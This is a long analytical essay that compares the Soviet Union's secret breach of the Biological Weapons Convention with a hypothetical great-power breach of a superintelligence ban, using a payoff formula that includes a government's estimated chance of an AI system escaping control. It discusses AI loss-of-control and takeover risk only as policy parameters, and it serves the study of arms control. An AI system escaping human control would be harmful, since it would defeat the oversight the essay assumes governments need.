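Biopreparat would have been a hard case for an AI system. Its institutes published real civilian research, and the Soviet government told other treaty members that the military site in Sverdlovsk held no pathogens. An AI system would have read the papers and the false declaration much faster than the CIA's analysts did, but it would have had no more access to the buildings. It might have been better at connecting scattered clues, such as the 1979 satellite images of Compound 19, whose importance American agencies missed for months. That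 would be useful, but it requires secret intelligence, which governments are reluctant to share with an international body.

### Negotiating about negotiations

The formal talks have proceeded separately from Trump's proposal. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it, and verification is one of the group's seven topics. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over that decision, later said it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock".

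The group was supposed to finish in December 2025 but ran out of time. The members' annual meeting that followed was meant to last three days but lasted one, because Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the previous two years. About a dozen delegations spoke and none openly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). They couldn't overrule Russia because the meetings work by consensus.

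CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by February 2026 there was "clear consensus" that the next review conference, in 2027, should create a new group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted the group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which the Soviet Union broke. Many other members wanted a wider scope, and some of them wanted it to cover Article X, which promises cooperation in peaceful biology. In August, American diplomats also questioned the phrase "legally-binding", and Russia pressed its proposal that states report on their military laboratories abroad (CBW Events, *WG9*, 2026).

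CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report by late August, but it gives reasons to be careful with that figure. Delegations had accepted some passages in private and then objected to them in the plenary. The chairman had also set aside two of the hardest questions, including how far the new bodies should work by consensus. If they work by consensus, Russia will be able to block them as it has blocked the annual meetings. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the issues still in dispute, so the argument over exports continues 25 years after the protocol failed.

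Even if the talks succeeded completely, they would lead only to another negotiation. The new group would start work in 2027 at the earliest, and its members would have to agree on what to verify, how to verify it, and whether states must cooperate. Bencini warned in August that if the talks failed, the whole process risked "imploding".

The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

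## What secret cheating shows about the strength of a taboo

For two decades the Soviet Union condemned biological weapons in public and prepared to make them in secret. Political scientists draw opposite lessons from this hypocrisy. Realists, who think states put their own survival and power first, see it as evidence that great powers obey rules only when it suits them. Constructivists, who think shared ideas of right and wrong help determine what states want, reply that a government wouldn't bother to hide a violation unless it expected others to condemn it. By lying, they argue, the Soviet government acknowledged the norm against these weapons.

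A cynical government would hide its cheating, and so would an ashamed one, so we can't tell from the secrecy alone which theory is right. We also need to know why the Soviet government kept the secret and how the ban changed what it did in private.

### What a denial proves

The political scientist Richard Price, who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, makes the constructivist case that a norm can remain valid when someone violates it, depending on how the violator justifies the act and how others respond. After a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that the attack was reinforcing the taboo. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, and the Syrian government soon agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. After another sarin attack, Price pointed out in Good Authority (2017) that everyone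 accused of using chemical weapons in Syria, even the Islamic State, had denied it.

One can fairly ask what evidence could count against this theory. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that commentators thought the norm had survived even though the threatened military strikes never happened and prosecutions looked unlikely.

Price thinks the tepid reaction to Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s reflected a weaker taboo, under which governments quietly tolerated chemical weapons outside the industrialised world. He also thinks the Bush administration may have damaged the taboo on torture more than Syria damaged the one on gas, because more governments were willing to follow its example. This suggests that a norm is weak if violators defend what they did, if other governments barely react, or if they copy the violation. In the First World War,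 Germany readily admitted using poison gas and argued that it was more humane than other weapons (Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, 2022).

The Soviet Union never defended biological weapons in this way, and the exposure of its program did not set off a rush to acquire them. But other governments hardly punished it. *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (Bentley, 2023) argues that the discovery of Biopreparat even strengthened the taboo. Its main example is that the United States did not restart its own program. This is weak evidence, because the United States had given up the weapons when it saw little use for them, and learning that the Soviets had them did not make them more useful.

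### Three reasons to keep the secret

Soviet leaders might have hidden the program because they were ashamed of it, because they feared punishment, or because they wanted their rivals to stay disarmed and undefended. Only shame would mean that they accepted the norm themselves. Fear of punishment would mean they knew that others accepted it. They could have wanted to surprise an enemy even if no norm existed, and governments hide many legal weapons for this reason.

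Moscow would probably have kept its biological weapons program secret even without a treaty to violate. The program was already secret in 1928, more than forty years before the BWC, when states could lawfully own biological weapons. The Soviet Union also hid most of its other military work. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, found that only the United States and Egypt ever publicly disclosed biological weapons capabilities while they had them.

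Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in 1989 provides a second test. By May 1990 Washington and London knew that the program existed and roughly what it was working on, so Moscow could no longer hope to surprise them completely. If Soviet leaders had lied only to preserve surprise, they would have had much less reason to keep lying, but they continued. *Biological weapons*, the talking points that Eduard Shevardnadze used with James Baker that August, states that "our state's credibility and prestige" were at issue. It also mentions a possible law to punish Soviet citizens who violated the convention. Such a law would have applied to most of the people who wrote the denial.

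| Period | Evidence of shame | Evidence of fear of punishment | Evidence of a wish to surprise rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–71: secret but lawful to own | None known among leaders | Weak, since owning the weapons was legal | Plausible, though Moscow hid most military work |
| 1972–89: secret and illegal | Some scientists objected; the leaders' views are unknown | Plausible, since Moscow wanted Western credits and technology | Strong in Zilinskas's reconstruction, but without documents |
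| 1989–92: partly exposed, still denied | Slight | Strong | Weak for the program's existence, stronger for its details |

There is very little sign of shame among the people who made the decisions. When the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, rejected a little openness in January 1990, he argued that it would contradict earlier denials. Hoffman's summaries of the Kremlin papers mention no official who objected that the weapons were wrong. Even Shevardnadze, who later called lying "always unproductive", was complaining that it doesn't work. But a Soviet official with moral doubts would have been unwise to put them in a memorandum to the defence minister, so the papers might not show them.

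The Soviet Union also used the taboo against its rivals. According to Leitenberg, Soviet officials began a campaign in 1949 that falsely accused the United States of biological attacks around the world, most famously in the Korean War. The accusations continued until some time between 1978 and 1988. They could only work on people who found germ warfare disgusting. Soviet leaders evidently understood that disgust, but it did not stop them from expanding their own program.

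The secrecy is good evidence that Soviet leaders thought other people held the norm, but poor evidence that they held it themselves. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who studied why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, reserves the word "taboo" for norms that are unthinkable to break. Soviet leaders budgeted for breaking the norm against biological weapons and built factories to make them, so in that sense they had no taboo against possessing them.

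A norm can still hinder someone who doesn't believe in it. In Paxton's collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), the biosecurity researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy itself slows weapons work. Scientists learn to handle living agents mainly by practice and by working with experienced colleagues, but a covert program separates its teams and limits what they can tell one another. Vector, the Siberian virus institute, could not produce the Soviet smallpox weapon until scientists from the military institute at Zagorsk came to train its staff, and even then it needed five years.

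The ban doesn't explain all of the Soviet program's difficulties. Soviet managers also divided up secret work in lawful weapons programs, and many of Vector's problems were technical. The ban probably made the program slower and more awkward than an open one would have been, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Using a weapon and owning one

Writers on taboos often treat use and possession as the same thing. Price and Tannenwald mostly study use, but Bentley, in her chapter of Paxton's collection, thinks the biological taboo makes states unwilling to own the weapons as well as to use them. She describes a taboo as a combination of disgust, social rejection and a belief that the forbidden thing is exceptionally dangerous. When states do acquire biological weapons, she writes, they hide them "because of the taboo". The Soviet record from before 1972 makes this hard to accept as a general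 explanation.

Restraint on using biological weapons and restraint on possessing them have very different histories. The introduction to the same collection cites a study that found 44 countries had come under suspicion of pursuing biological weapons in the century since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a program, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Cross and Carus count just one case of large-scale use, by Japan against China during the Second World War. At first sight, the taboo on use looks strong and the taboo on possession looks weak.

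The gap is less impressive given how little most of the programs could do. Most had fewer than a hundred staff and never produced an effective weapon, so their governments could not have fought a large biological war even if they had wanted to. Cross and Carus conclude that only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means for large-scale attacks. Each also had to worry about nuclear retaliation from the other.

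Cross and Carus think low military utility explains the lack of biological warfare better than a taboo does. They add that governments happily outlaw weapons they consider useless, especially if they get diplomatic credit for it. Bentley answers that some analysts consider the weapons effective, and that if they are, something other than uselessness must explain why states don't use them. That inference is right, but fear of retaliation would explain it as well as a taboo would.

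The utility argument has problems too. It fits the American decision to renounce the weapons, but Soviet leaders spent twenty years on a weapon that Cross and Carus consider nearly useless. It also doesn't easily explain why programs became rarer if the weapons were always of little use. By Cross and Carus's count, the number of offensive programs peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the BWC took effect. According to a US report of April 2025, only Russia and North Korea have one today. Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programs largely to changes of regime. In those cases the people who wanted the weapons lost power, which gives little support to either theory.

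They reasonably concede that the "almost universal desire" to hide such programs suggests that norms matter. But a norm that leads states to hide their weapons programs may be much less effective at preventing those programs.

The record on possession is the part of this history that matters for a promise not to build superintelligence. The record on use is much better but gives little reassurance, because a government would break such a promise by building the system, even if it never used it against anyone.

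### An exemption everyone can see

Governments that want to keep a forbidden weapon can also ask for an exemption. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave one to the five countries that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members had to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty offered them help with civilian nuclear energy, and all parties, including the five, promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

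Many non-nuclear states consider this bargain unfair, and the five have been slow to keep their side of it. But because everyone knows who has the weapons, other states can seek an ally's protection, demand something in return, or refuse to join, as India, Pakistan and Israel did. A secret exemption gives them none of these choices. When the Soviet Union secretly exempted itself from the BWC, other members kept their side of the agreement without knowing they were getting less than it promised.

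An open exemption would also have been worth less to Moscow than secret cheating. The United States would hardly have agreed to a treaty that let only the Soviet Union keep biological weapons, so any exemption would have covered both countries. By cheating, Moscow could have biological weapons while its main rival did not. This is one more reason to think Moscow kept the program secret for military advantage, although no surviving document shows a Soviet official comparing the two options.

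Open exemptions probably weaken a taboo more than secret ones do, though secret ones do more damage to trust. If five governments declare that they need nuclear weapons for their security, it becomes harder to persuade people that owning such weapons is unthinkable. Part of the aim of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is to correct this by banning the weapons for everyone. Bentley recommends the treaty as a model for biological arms control because it was designed to stigmatise nuclear weapons. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined, so the treaty is mainly evidence that governments without such weapons are willing to stigmatise them.

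The BWC has the opposite weakness. It gives no state special privileges, and its preamble clearly condemns using disease as a weapon, but that moral clarity also let a sponsor that was secretly cheating look as if it were complying.

### People who only say they agree

In *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) tried to measure how many Americans are "insincere norm-holders", people who support a norm in public but reject it in private. An ordinary survey can't detect them because they give the same answer as sincere supporters when asked directly.

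The researchers therefore ran three list experiments, in which they randomly divided respondents into two groups. One group saw a list of ordinary statements and reported how many they agreed with, but not which ones. The other group did the same with that list plus a sensitive statement about using chemical weapons. Nobody had to admit to a particular opinion, but the difference between the groups' average counts gave an estimate of how many people agreed with the sensitive statement.

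Suppose, for illustration, that the first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.35. The difference is 0.25, so about 25% of people support using chemical weapons. If only 10% admit this when researchers ask directly, about 15% of people are concealing their support.

Between 10% and 17% of Americans concealed their support for using chemical weapons when researchers asked them directly. The researchers' summary for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy puts the concealed share at about 15% and open support at about 10%, so roughly a quarter of the public was willing to use the weapons.

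The method gets more honest answers but less precise estimates. If each group had 1,000 people and their answers had a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of total support would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so it matters that three experiments gave broadly similar results. The method also assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people respond to the others, which might not be true if the statement shocks them.

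The study shows that a norm can look stronger than it is even in a democracy, where people risk little more than embarrassment by disagreeing. It also suggests that most Americans who say they oppose chemical weapons mean it. But it provides little evidence of what a government would do.

A survey respondent answers a hypothetical question alone, in a few seconds and without consequences. A leader may fear that a rival is building the weapon, and hears from generals, scientists and intelligence officers, some of whom want it. Leaders are also unusual people, having fought their way to power. The survey asked about using gas, whereas the Politburo had to decide whether to develop and keep disease agents. And a secret program doesn't need the support of a quarter of the population. It may not even need the leader's, because the SS pursued offensive biological weapons against Hitler's explicit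 orders, according to Cross and Carus.

Blair, Chu and Schwartz extend the idea to leaders. They point to Bashar al-Assad, who said of chemical weapons that "morally this is not acceptable" but authorised their use against Syrians. Vladimir Putin also endorsed the norm while his government denied trying to poison the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Such denials can work, since about half of Russians doubted that anyone had poisoned Navalny.

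However, some of these leaders may have sincerely supported the ban and still been willing to break it if they expected to get away with it. A leader could prefer a world where nobody has biological weapons to one where every major power does, but like best a world where only his own country has them. Brezhnev may have been this kind of supporter, and asking him whether he favoured the treaty would not have revealed it.

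Comparing a government's public statements with its private papers is the closest equivalent to a list experiment. This comparison is possible only for the last years of the Soviet program, and it isn't possible at all for most great powers.

### Two sponsors with a better record

The Soviet Union was one of three sponsors of the BWC, and the other two don't seem to have run a secret program like Biopreparat. Britain had given up its offensive program before it proposed the ban, and nobody has produced evidence of a later one. According to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*, the United States has had none since Nixon ended its offensive program in 1969.

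American and British compliance with the ban is weaker evidence for the power of a taboo than it looks, because neither country had to give up anything it still wanted. To see whether a norm can restrain a great power, we need a case where that power thought the forbidden weapon was valuable. The Soviet Union is the only one of the three sponsors known to have thought so after 1972, and it secretly broke the ban.

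The American record is also imperfect. Three secret US biodefence projects came to light in 2001. In Clear Vision, the CIA worked on a Soviet bomblet from 1997 to 2000. In Bacchus, a Pentagon plant in Nevada made about two pounds of harmless bacteria that behave like anthrax. The third project, Jefferson, included a plan to copy a Russian anthrax strain that could defeat a vaccine, in quantities of no more than a gram.

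In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, the legal scholar Christian Enemark compares each project with the wording of the BWC. He points out that the treaty's first article permits biological agents for protective purposes, but makes no such exception for weapons and means of delivery "designed" for hostile use. You can stir paint with a rifle, he writes, but a rifle is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, Clear Vision was the most likely violation, Bacchus was questionable, and Jefferson was probably defensible. The CIA answered that its device lacked a fuse and other parts and that its purpose was defensive.

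Even the position of James Leonard, the treaty's chief American negotiator, is hard to determine. In *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), he called the research the reporters described to him "foolish, but not illegal". But Enemark cites him as explaining that the BWC was never meant to legitimise building delivery devices for defence.

The projects were tiny compared with Biopreparat, whose factory at Stepnogorsk alone could have made hundreds of tons of anthrax. American officials argued about whether the projects broke the BWC. A State Department official said the treaty banned even a partial model of a bomb, and a White House lawyer led a review across several departments. By contrast, most Biopreparat scientists say nobody told them about the BWC. The CIA ended Clear Vision during Clinton's last year in office.

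But the secrecy was uncomfortably similar to that of the Soviet program. The Pentagon didn't tell the White House about its germ factory, and nobody briefed President Clinton on the projects. Officials told Miller and colleagues that a significant reason for rejecting the inspection protocol that summer was to keep such work secret. A Pentagon spokeswoman said "Absolutely not" when a reporter asked her about this.

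Brugger (2001) found in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that European governments said nothing in public about the disclosures. One European official worried privately that other countries could now more easily pass off suspicious work as defence. Leonard remarked that marginal violations rarely become big issues unless a government takes them up for its own reasons.

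The projects also suggest that a state can weaken a norm by reinterpreting it, without denying or renouncing it. In 1989 the commander of the US Army's main biodefence laboratory told the Senate that the BWC prohibited research to make microorganisms more virulent or easier to disperse. By 2004 a new US government biodefence centre was planning work in much the same areas. In 2005 the State Department cited Chinese studies of how bacteria survive in aerosols when it accused China of keeping parts of an offensive capability. Enemark reasonably calls this a double standard.

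### Russia under two other treaties

Russia's record under other agreements changes the comparison. Russia joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a permanent inspectorate, and by September 2017 had destroyed the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents it had declared. Six months later, somebody tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. A British woman later died from the same poison. In 2020, laboratories found a similar agent in samples from Navalny. Western governments blamed the Russian state for both attacks, and Russia denied them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) lists Russia with Syria and North Korea as high-profile violators.

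The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, under inspections that ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and NATO later endorsed the charge. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had disguised the work by testing the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other types of missile, and over short distances from a mobile one. Russia denied that the missile had a banned range and accused the United States of violating the treaty. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

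The missile case raises a problem for the constructivist argument. Hardly anyone finds a medium-range missile more disgusting than a long-range one, so there was no taboo to acknowledge, yet Russia still hid and denied the violation. Governments seem to deny breaking most treaties, probably because an admission would free the other side from its obligations and give it a grievance. A denial may therefore reflect only a wish to avoid those consequences. To infer a taboo, we need more specific evidence, such as the moral language that Soviet propaganda used about germ warfare.

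| State and treaty | Conduct inspectors could check | Conduct they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, BWC | No inspections under the treaty | No known offensive program |
| United States, BWC | No inspections under the treaty | No known offensive program; disputed biodefence projects |
| Soviet Union and Russia, BWC | None until the first visits in 1991 | Large offensive program, which Moscow admitted had run until 1992 |
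| Russia, chemical weapons ban | Destroyed its declared stocks | Nerve agent attacks, according to Western governments |
| Soviet Union and Russia, 1987 missile treaty | Destroyed its declared missiles | A forbidden missile, according to the United States and NATO |

In the last two rows, the same country kept the parts of an agreement that inspectors could count and broke parts they couldn't easily see. This is some evidence that verification mattered more than how strongly people disapproved of the weapon. But Russia may have been more willing to destroy the declared weapons because they were old and expensive to maintain, and the leaders who destroyed the missiles were not the ones who built the new missile. The evidence for the violations also comes largely from governments hostile to Russia, although the laboratory findings on the nerve agents are strong.

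The United States, like Russia, has secretly broken a ban it publicly supported, though outside arms control. It had ratified the convention against torture and condemned other countries for breaking it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held prisoners in secret prisons and waterboarded some of them, while Justice Department lawyers defined torture so narrowly that the agency could claim it wasn't committing any. President Bush said in 2005, "We do not torture." An independent press and a powerful legislature didn't prevent the violation, but they helped expose it within a few years.

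They also make the American record under the BWC more believable. Reporters learned of Clear Vision about a year after it ended, so it's hard to imagine they would have missed thousands of people making anthrax bombs for half a century. A team of thirty could more easily have gone unnoticed, since Cross and Carus think intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small covert programs.

We can't estimate from these cases how often great powers cheat. One of the BWC's three sponsors broke the treaty on a large scale, but even if all three were equally and independently likely to do so, that result would be statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Adding Russia's record under other treaties doesn't help much, because that counts the same state again, with many of the same institutions and habits. The sample is also biased towards cheats who got caught.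 We know so much about Biopreparat because defectors talked and the Soviet Union collapsed, and a great power that cheated successfully and stayed intact would be listed in the table as honest.

But the Soviet case alone shows that a government's public support for a taboo, however vocal or long-lasting, does not guarantee that the government shares it.

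## Why a great power might cheat on a superintelligence ban

By early December 2026 no great power had endorsed a ban on superintelligence, so we can't yet observe whether one would comply. But several governments have said publicly what they want from AI, which gives some idea of how tempting cheating would be.

### What governments have endorsed so far

The best-known call for a ban came from private citizens and does not bind any government. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mike Mullen.

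In September 2026, Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders, and make it US policy to seek international agreements against it. Its definition includes AI that merely matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it would ban more than superintelligence in the usual sense. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

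President Trump opposes much weaker measures than a ban. "We oppose any form of robust regulation," he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). His administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, so its agreements can sound more relevant than they are. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The pact calls for internal controls, audits and board oversight at the companies, but doesn't stop any of them from building superintelligence.

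The same vocabulary has spread to diplomacy. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for handling serious AI incidents, though it isn't clear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the channel, but their summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement restricts how armies use AI but not what either country builds, a gap similar to the one in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

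China's government is officially more worried about AI than America's is. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China's internet regulator has warned since 2024 that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. But the government also wants much more AI, and in Shenzhen Xi called it one of the engines of growth. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for human control with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

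Britain has gone furthest in asking for an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will adopt during Britain's 2027 presidency. Burnham warned on 30 November that AI which improves itself without human direction would be "a dangerous tipping point". He did not call for a ban, but he wants developers to report incidents quickly, independent experts to check their work, and people to be able to step in when a system goes wrong.

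Xi and Burnham both endorse human control, but that is not a promise not to build superintelligence. A government that believed it could control a superintelligence could build one and think it had kept its word. Like the purpose test in the BWC, the principle depends on something outsiders can't see, in this case how confident the government is and whether that confidence is justified. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would go much further. Its parties would promise not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence at all.

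### When cheating would pay

Suppose the great powers did sign a ban like that. One of them is considering a secret project, and compares it with keeping its promise, which it counts as worth zero. A simple formula gives the value of the project:

Value of cheating = (1 − p)G − pC − qD

Here p is the chance that others catch the project in time to stop it, G is the gain if they don't, and C is the penalty if they do. The government's estimate of the chance that the system escapes control is q, and D is the loss if it does.

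With the invented values G = 100, C = 50, p = 0.2 and D = 1,000, the government has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 50. Cheating is therefore worth 80 − 10 = 70 before accounting for the risk of losing control. If the government thinks that risk is 5%, it subtracts 50, and cheating is worth 20. At 10%, it subtracts 100, and cheating is worth −30. The break-even point is 7%.

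| Government's estimate of the chance of escape (q) | Value if nobody is watching (p = 0) | Value if p = 0.2 | Value if p = 0.6 | Chance of being caught at which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 70 | 10 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | −40 | 33% |
| 10% | 0 | −30 | −90 | 0% |
| 20% | −100 | −130 | −190 | 0% |

A government that believes the danger is above 10% would refuse to build the system even if nobody were watching. If its scientists persuade it that the danger is only 1%, this restraint almost disappears, and other countries would need a 60% chance of catching the project to deter it. The government might have sincerely called superintelligence a threat to humanity in public and still cheat, because its decision depends on how dangerous it thinks its own project would be.

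The formula is crude in two ways. It subtracts the full qD, even though a system can't escape if others stop the project in time, and it counts the government's gain even if its system escapes. Correcting both gives (1 − p)[(1 − q)G − qD] − pC, which is 26 at q = 5% and −18 at q = 10%. The break-even value of q rises only to about 8%.

The size of D relative to G matters much more. If the government counts human extinction as a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even point in the original formula falls to 0.7%. If it thinks the gain would be 300 instead of 100, the break-even point rises to 23%. A leader who expected to lose a war might also see extinction as a smaller additional loss.

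qD was small for the Soviet leaders. After the leak at Sverdlovsk, the military simply moved much of its anthrax work to Stepnogorsk. A smallpox leak would have been far worse, but Soviet leaders had little reason to think an accident could destroy the state. Superintelligence, however, might threaten the government that built it at least as much as that government's enemies. This risk is the best reason to expect great powers to keep a superintelligence ban more faithfully than the Soviet Union kept the BWC.

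A great power would have much more to gain from cheating on a superintelligence ban than the Soviet Union had from breaking the biological weapons ban. The Soviet military never found a good way to use its biological weapons against the United States. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China. Bessent told reporters that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Leaders who talk this way about today's AI would probably consider superintelligence very valuable.

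A country would gain more by cheating as more of the others kept the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban led by the United States and China. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If every other country had stopped, even a slow secret project would eventually take the lead. Some supporters of the Soviet program may have reasoned this way after Nixon closed the American one. The reasoning would appeal most to whichever country was behind when the ban began, although the leading country would have less work left to reach superintelligence.

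In this example, the penalty matters less than the risk of losing the project. At p = 0.2, the threat of a penalty lowers the government's expected payoff by 10, while the risk of losing the project lowers it by 20. Russia faced almost no penalty for Biopreparat and received aid instead. The prison terms in Sanders and Casar's bill would frighten companies, but a government running its own secret project would be unlikely to prosecute the people it had hired. The rival's response could be much worse for the cheater than it was for Moscow, though. The United States did not restart its biological weapons program when it learned of the Soviet one, but a country that caught its rival building superintelligence might well abandon the ban and race to build its own.

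### Who tells a government how dangerous it is

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so governments can't measure q and have to rely on experts, who disagree widely. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most of the others presumably gave lower figures, so a government that wanted an estimate below 7% could easily find a respectable scientist who held that view.

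These estimates also describe AI in general, whereas q describes one project. A president might accept that careless companies have a 20% chance of causing a disaster and still believe that the country's best scientists, working without commercial pressure, had reduced it to 2%. With q at 2%, cheating in the example is worth 50.

Fear of superintelligence restrains a government only if it thinks its own restraint reduces the danger. All of Amodei's range lies above the break-even point of 7%, yet his company builds some of the most advanced AI in the world. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and is building it too. Scher and colleagues explain this as a collective action problem, in which each developer thinks the others will go ahead whatever it does. Musk has said that this is true of him. The formula assumes that keeping the ban is worth zero, but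 it would be worth much less than zero to a government that expected its rivals to build superintelligence anyway.

Official advisers have started to give governments pessimistic advice. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That should raise any honest estimate of q. But a government with a secret project would want few people to know about it, which would give it a reason not to consult such an institute.

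A government deciding whether to cheat would hear mostly from people who wanted the project to go ahead, as Brezhnev did from Ovchinnikov, who wanted to rebuild Soviet biology. Even honest advisers can produce this bias. Suppose five equally competent teams estimate the chance of losing control at 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%. Their average is 10%, at which cheating is worth −30. The team with the 4% estimate is the most likely to volunteer to build the system, and at 4% cheating is worth 30. A leader who asks only the volunteers would therefore wrongly conclude that cheating is worthwhile.

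The first of two serious objections to this parallel is that AI scientists have behaved very differently from Soviet biologists. Many AI researchers have publicly warned that their technology could kill everyone, and Ovchinnikov's colleagues gave no such warning about genetic weapons. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Every head of government has probably heard such a warning by now, so it is harder to believe that a leader would approve a project without knowing that it might be dangerous. But the scientists who give these warnings would also be the least likely to join the project. A government would not need to consult them, just as Brezhnev's health minister did not need to consult the doctors who would have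 refused to work on anthrax.

The second objection is that AI researchers don't need the state. Only the Communist Party could pay for Ovchinnikov's laboratories, whereas private investors now finance AI on an enormous scale. But under a ban, investors would stop paying for the illegal work, and thousands of talented people would lose the research they had built their careers on. Much like the Soviet geneticists after Lysenko, they could continue it only in a secret government project. Many could move to permitted work on existing AI, and some would be relieved to stop, but a secret project would need only a small fraction of them.

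### A rival that might be cheating

Leaders in the US and China already describe the other country's AI as a threat. Chinese state security minister Chen Yixin has warned that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. Bessent has spoken in similar terms about Chinese models. There is no ban today, and neither man was describing a hidden program, but under a ban, governments that see each other this way would probably find it easy to believe rumours of a secret project.

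Under the formula, such a belief could make cheating worthwhile even if the government's view of the technology stays the same. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is cheating, and that losing to the rival has a value of −100. If its own project would prevent this loss, success is worth 150 instead of 100. At q = 10%, the value of cheating rises from −30 to 10, and the break-even point rises from 7% to 11%.

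A government in this position might also justify cheating on the grounds that the danger exists whatever it does. This would usually be a mistake, because a second project adds its own risk. If each project has an independent 10% chance of losing control, adding a second raises the chance that at least one does from 10% to 19%. The argument works only if the second project would replace the first, for example by finishing sooner and then stopping it. Leaders under pressure might overlook this condition or assume that they would win.

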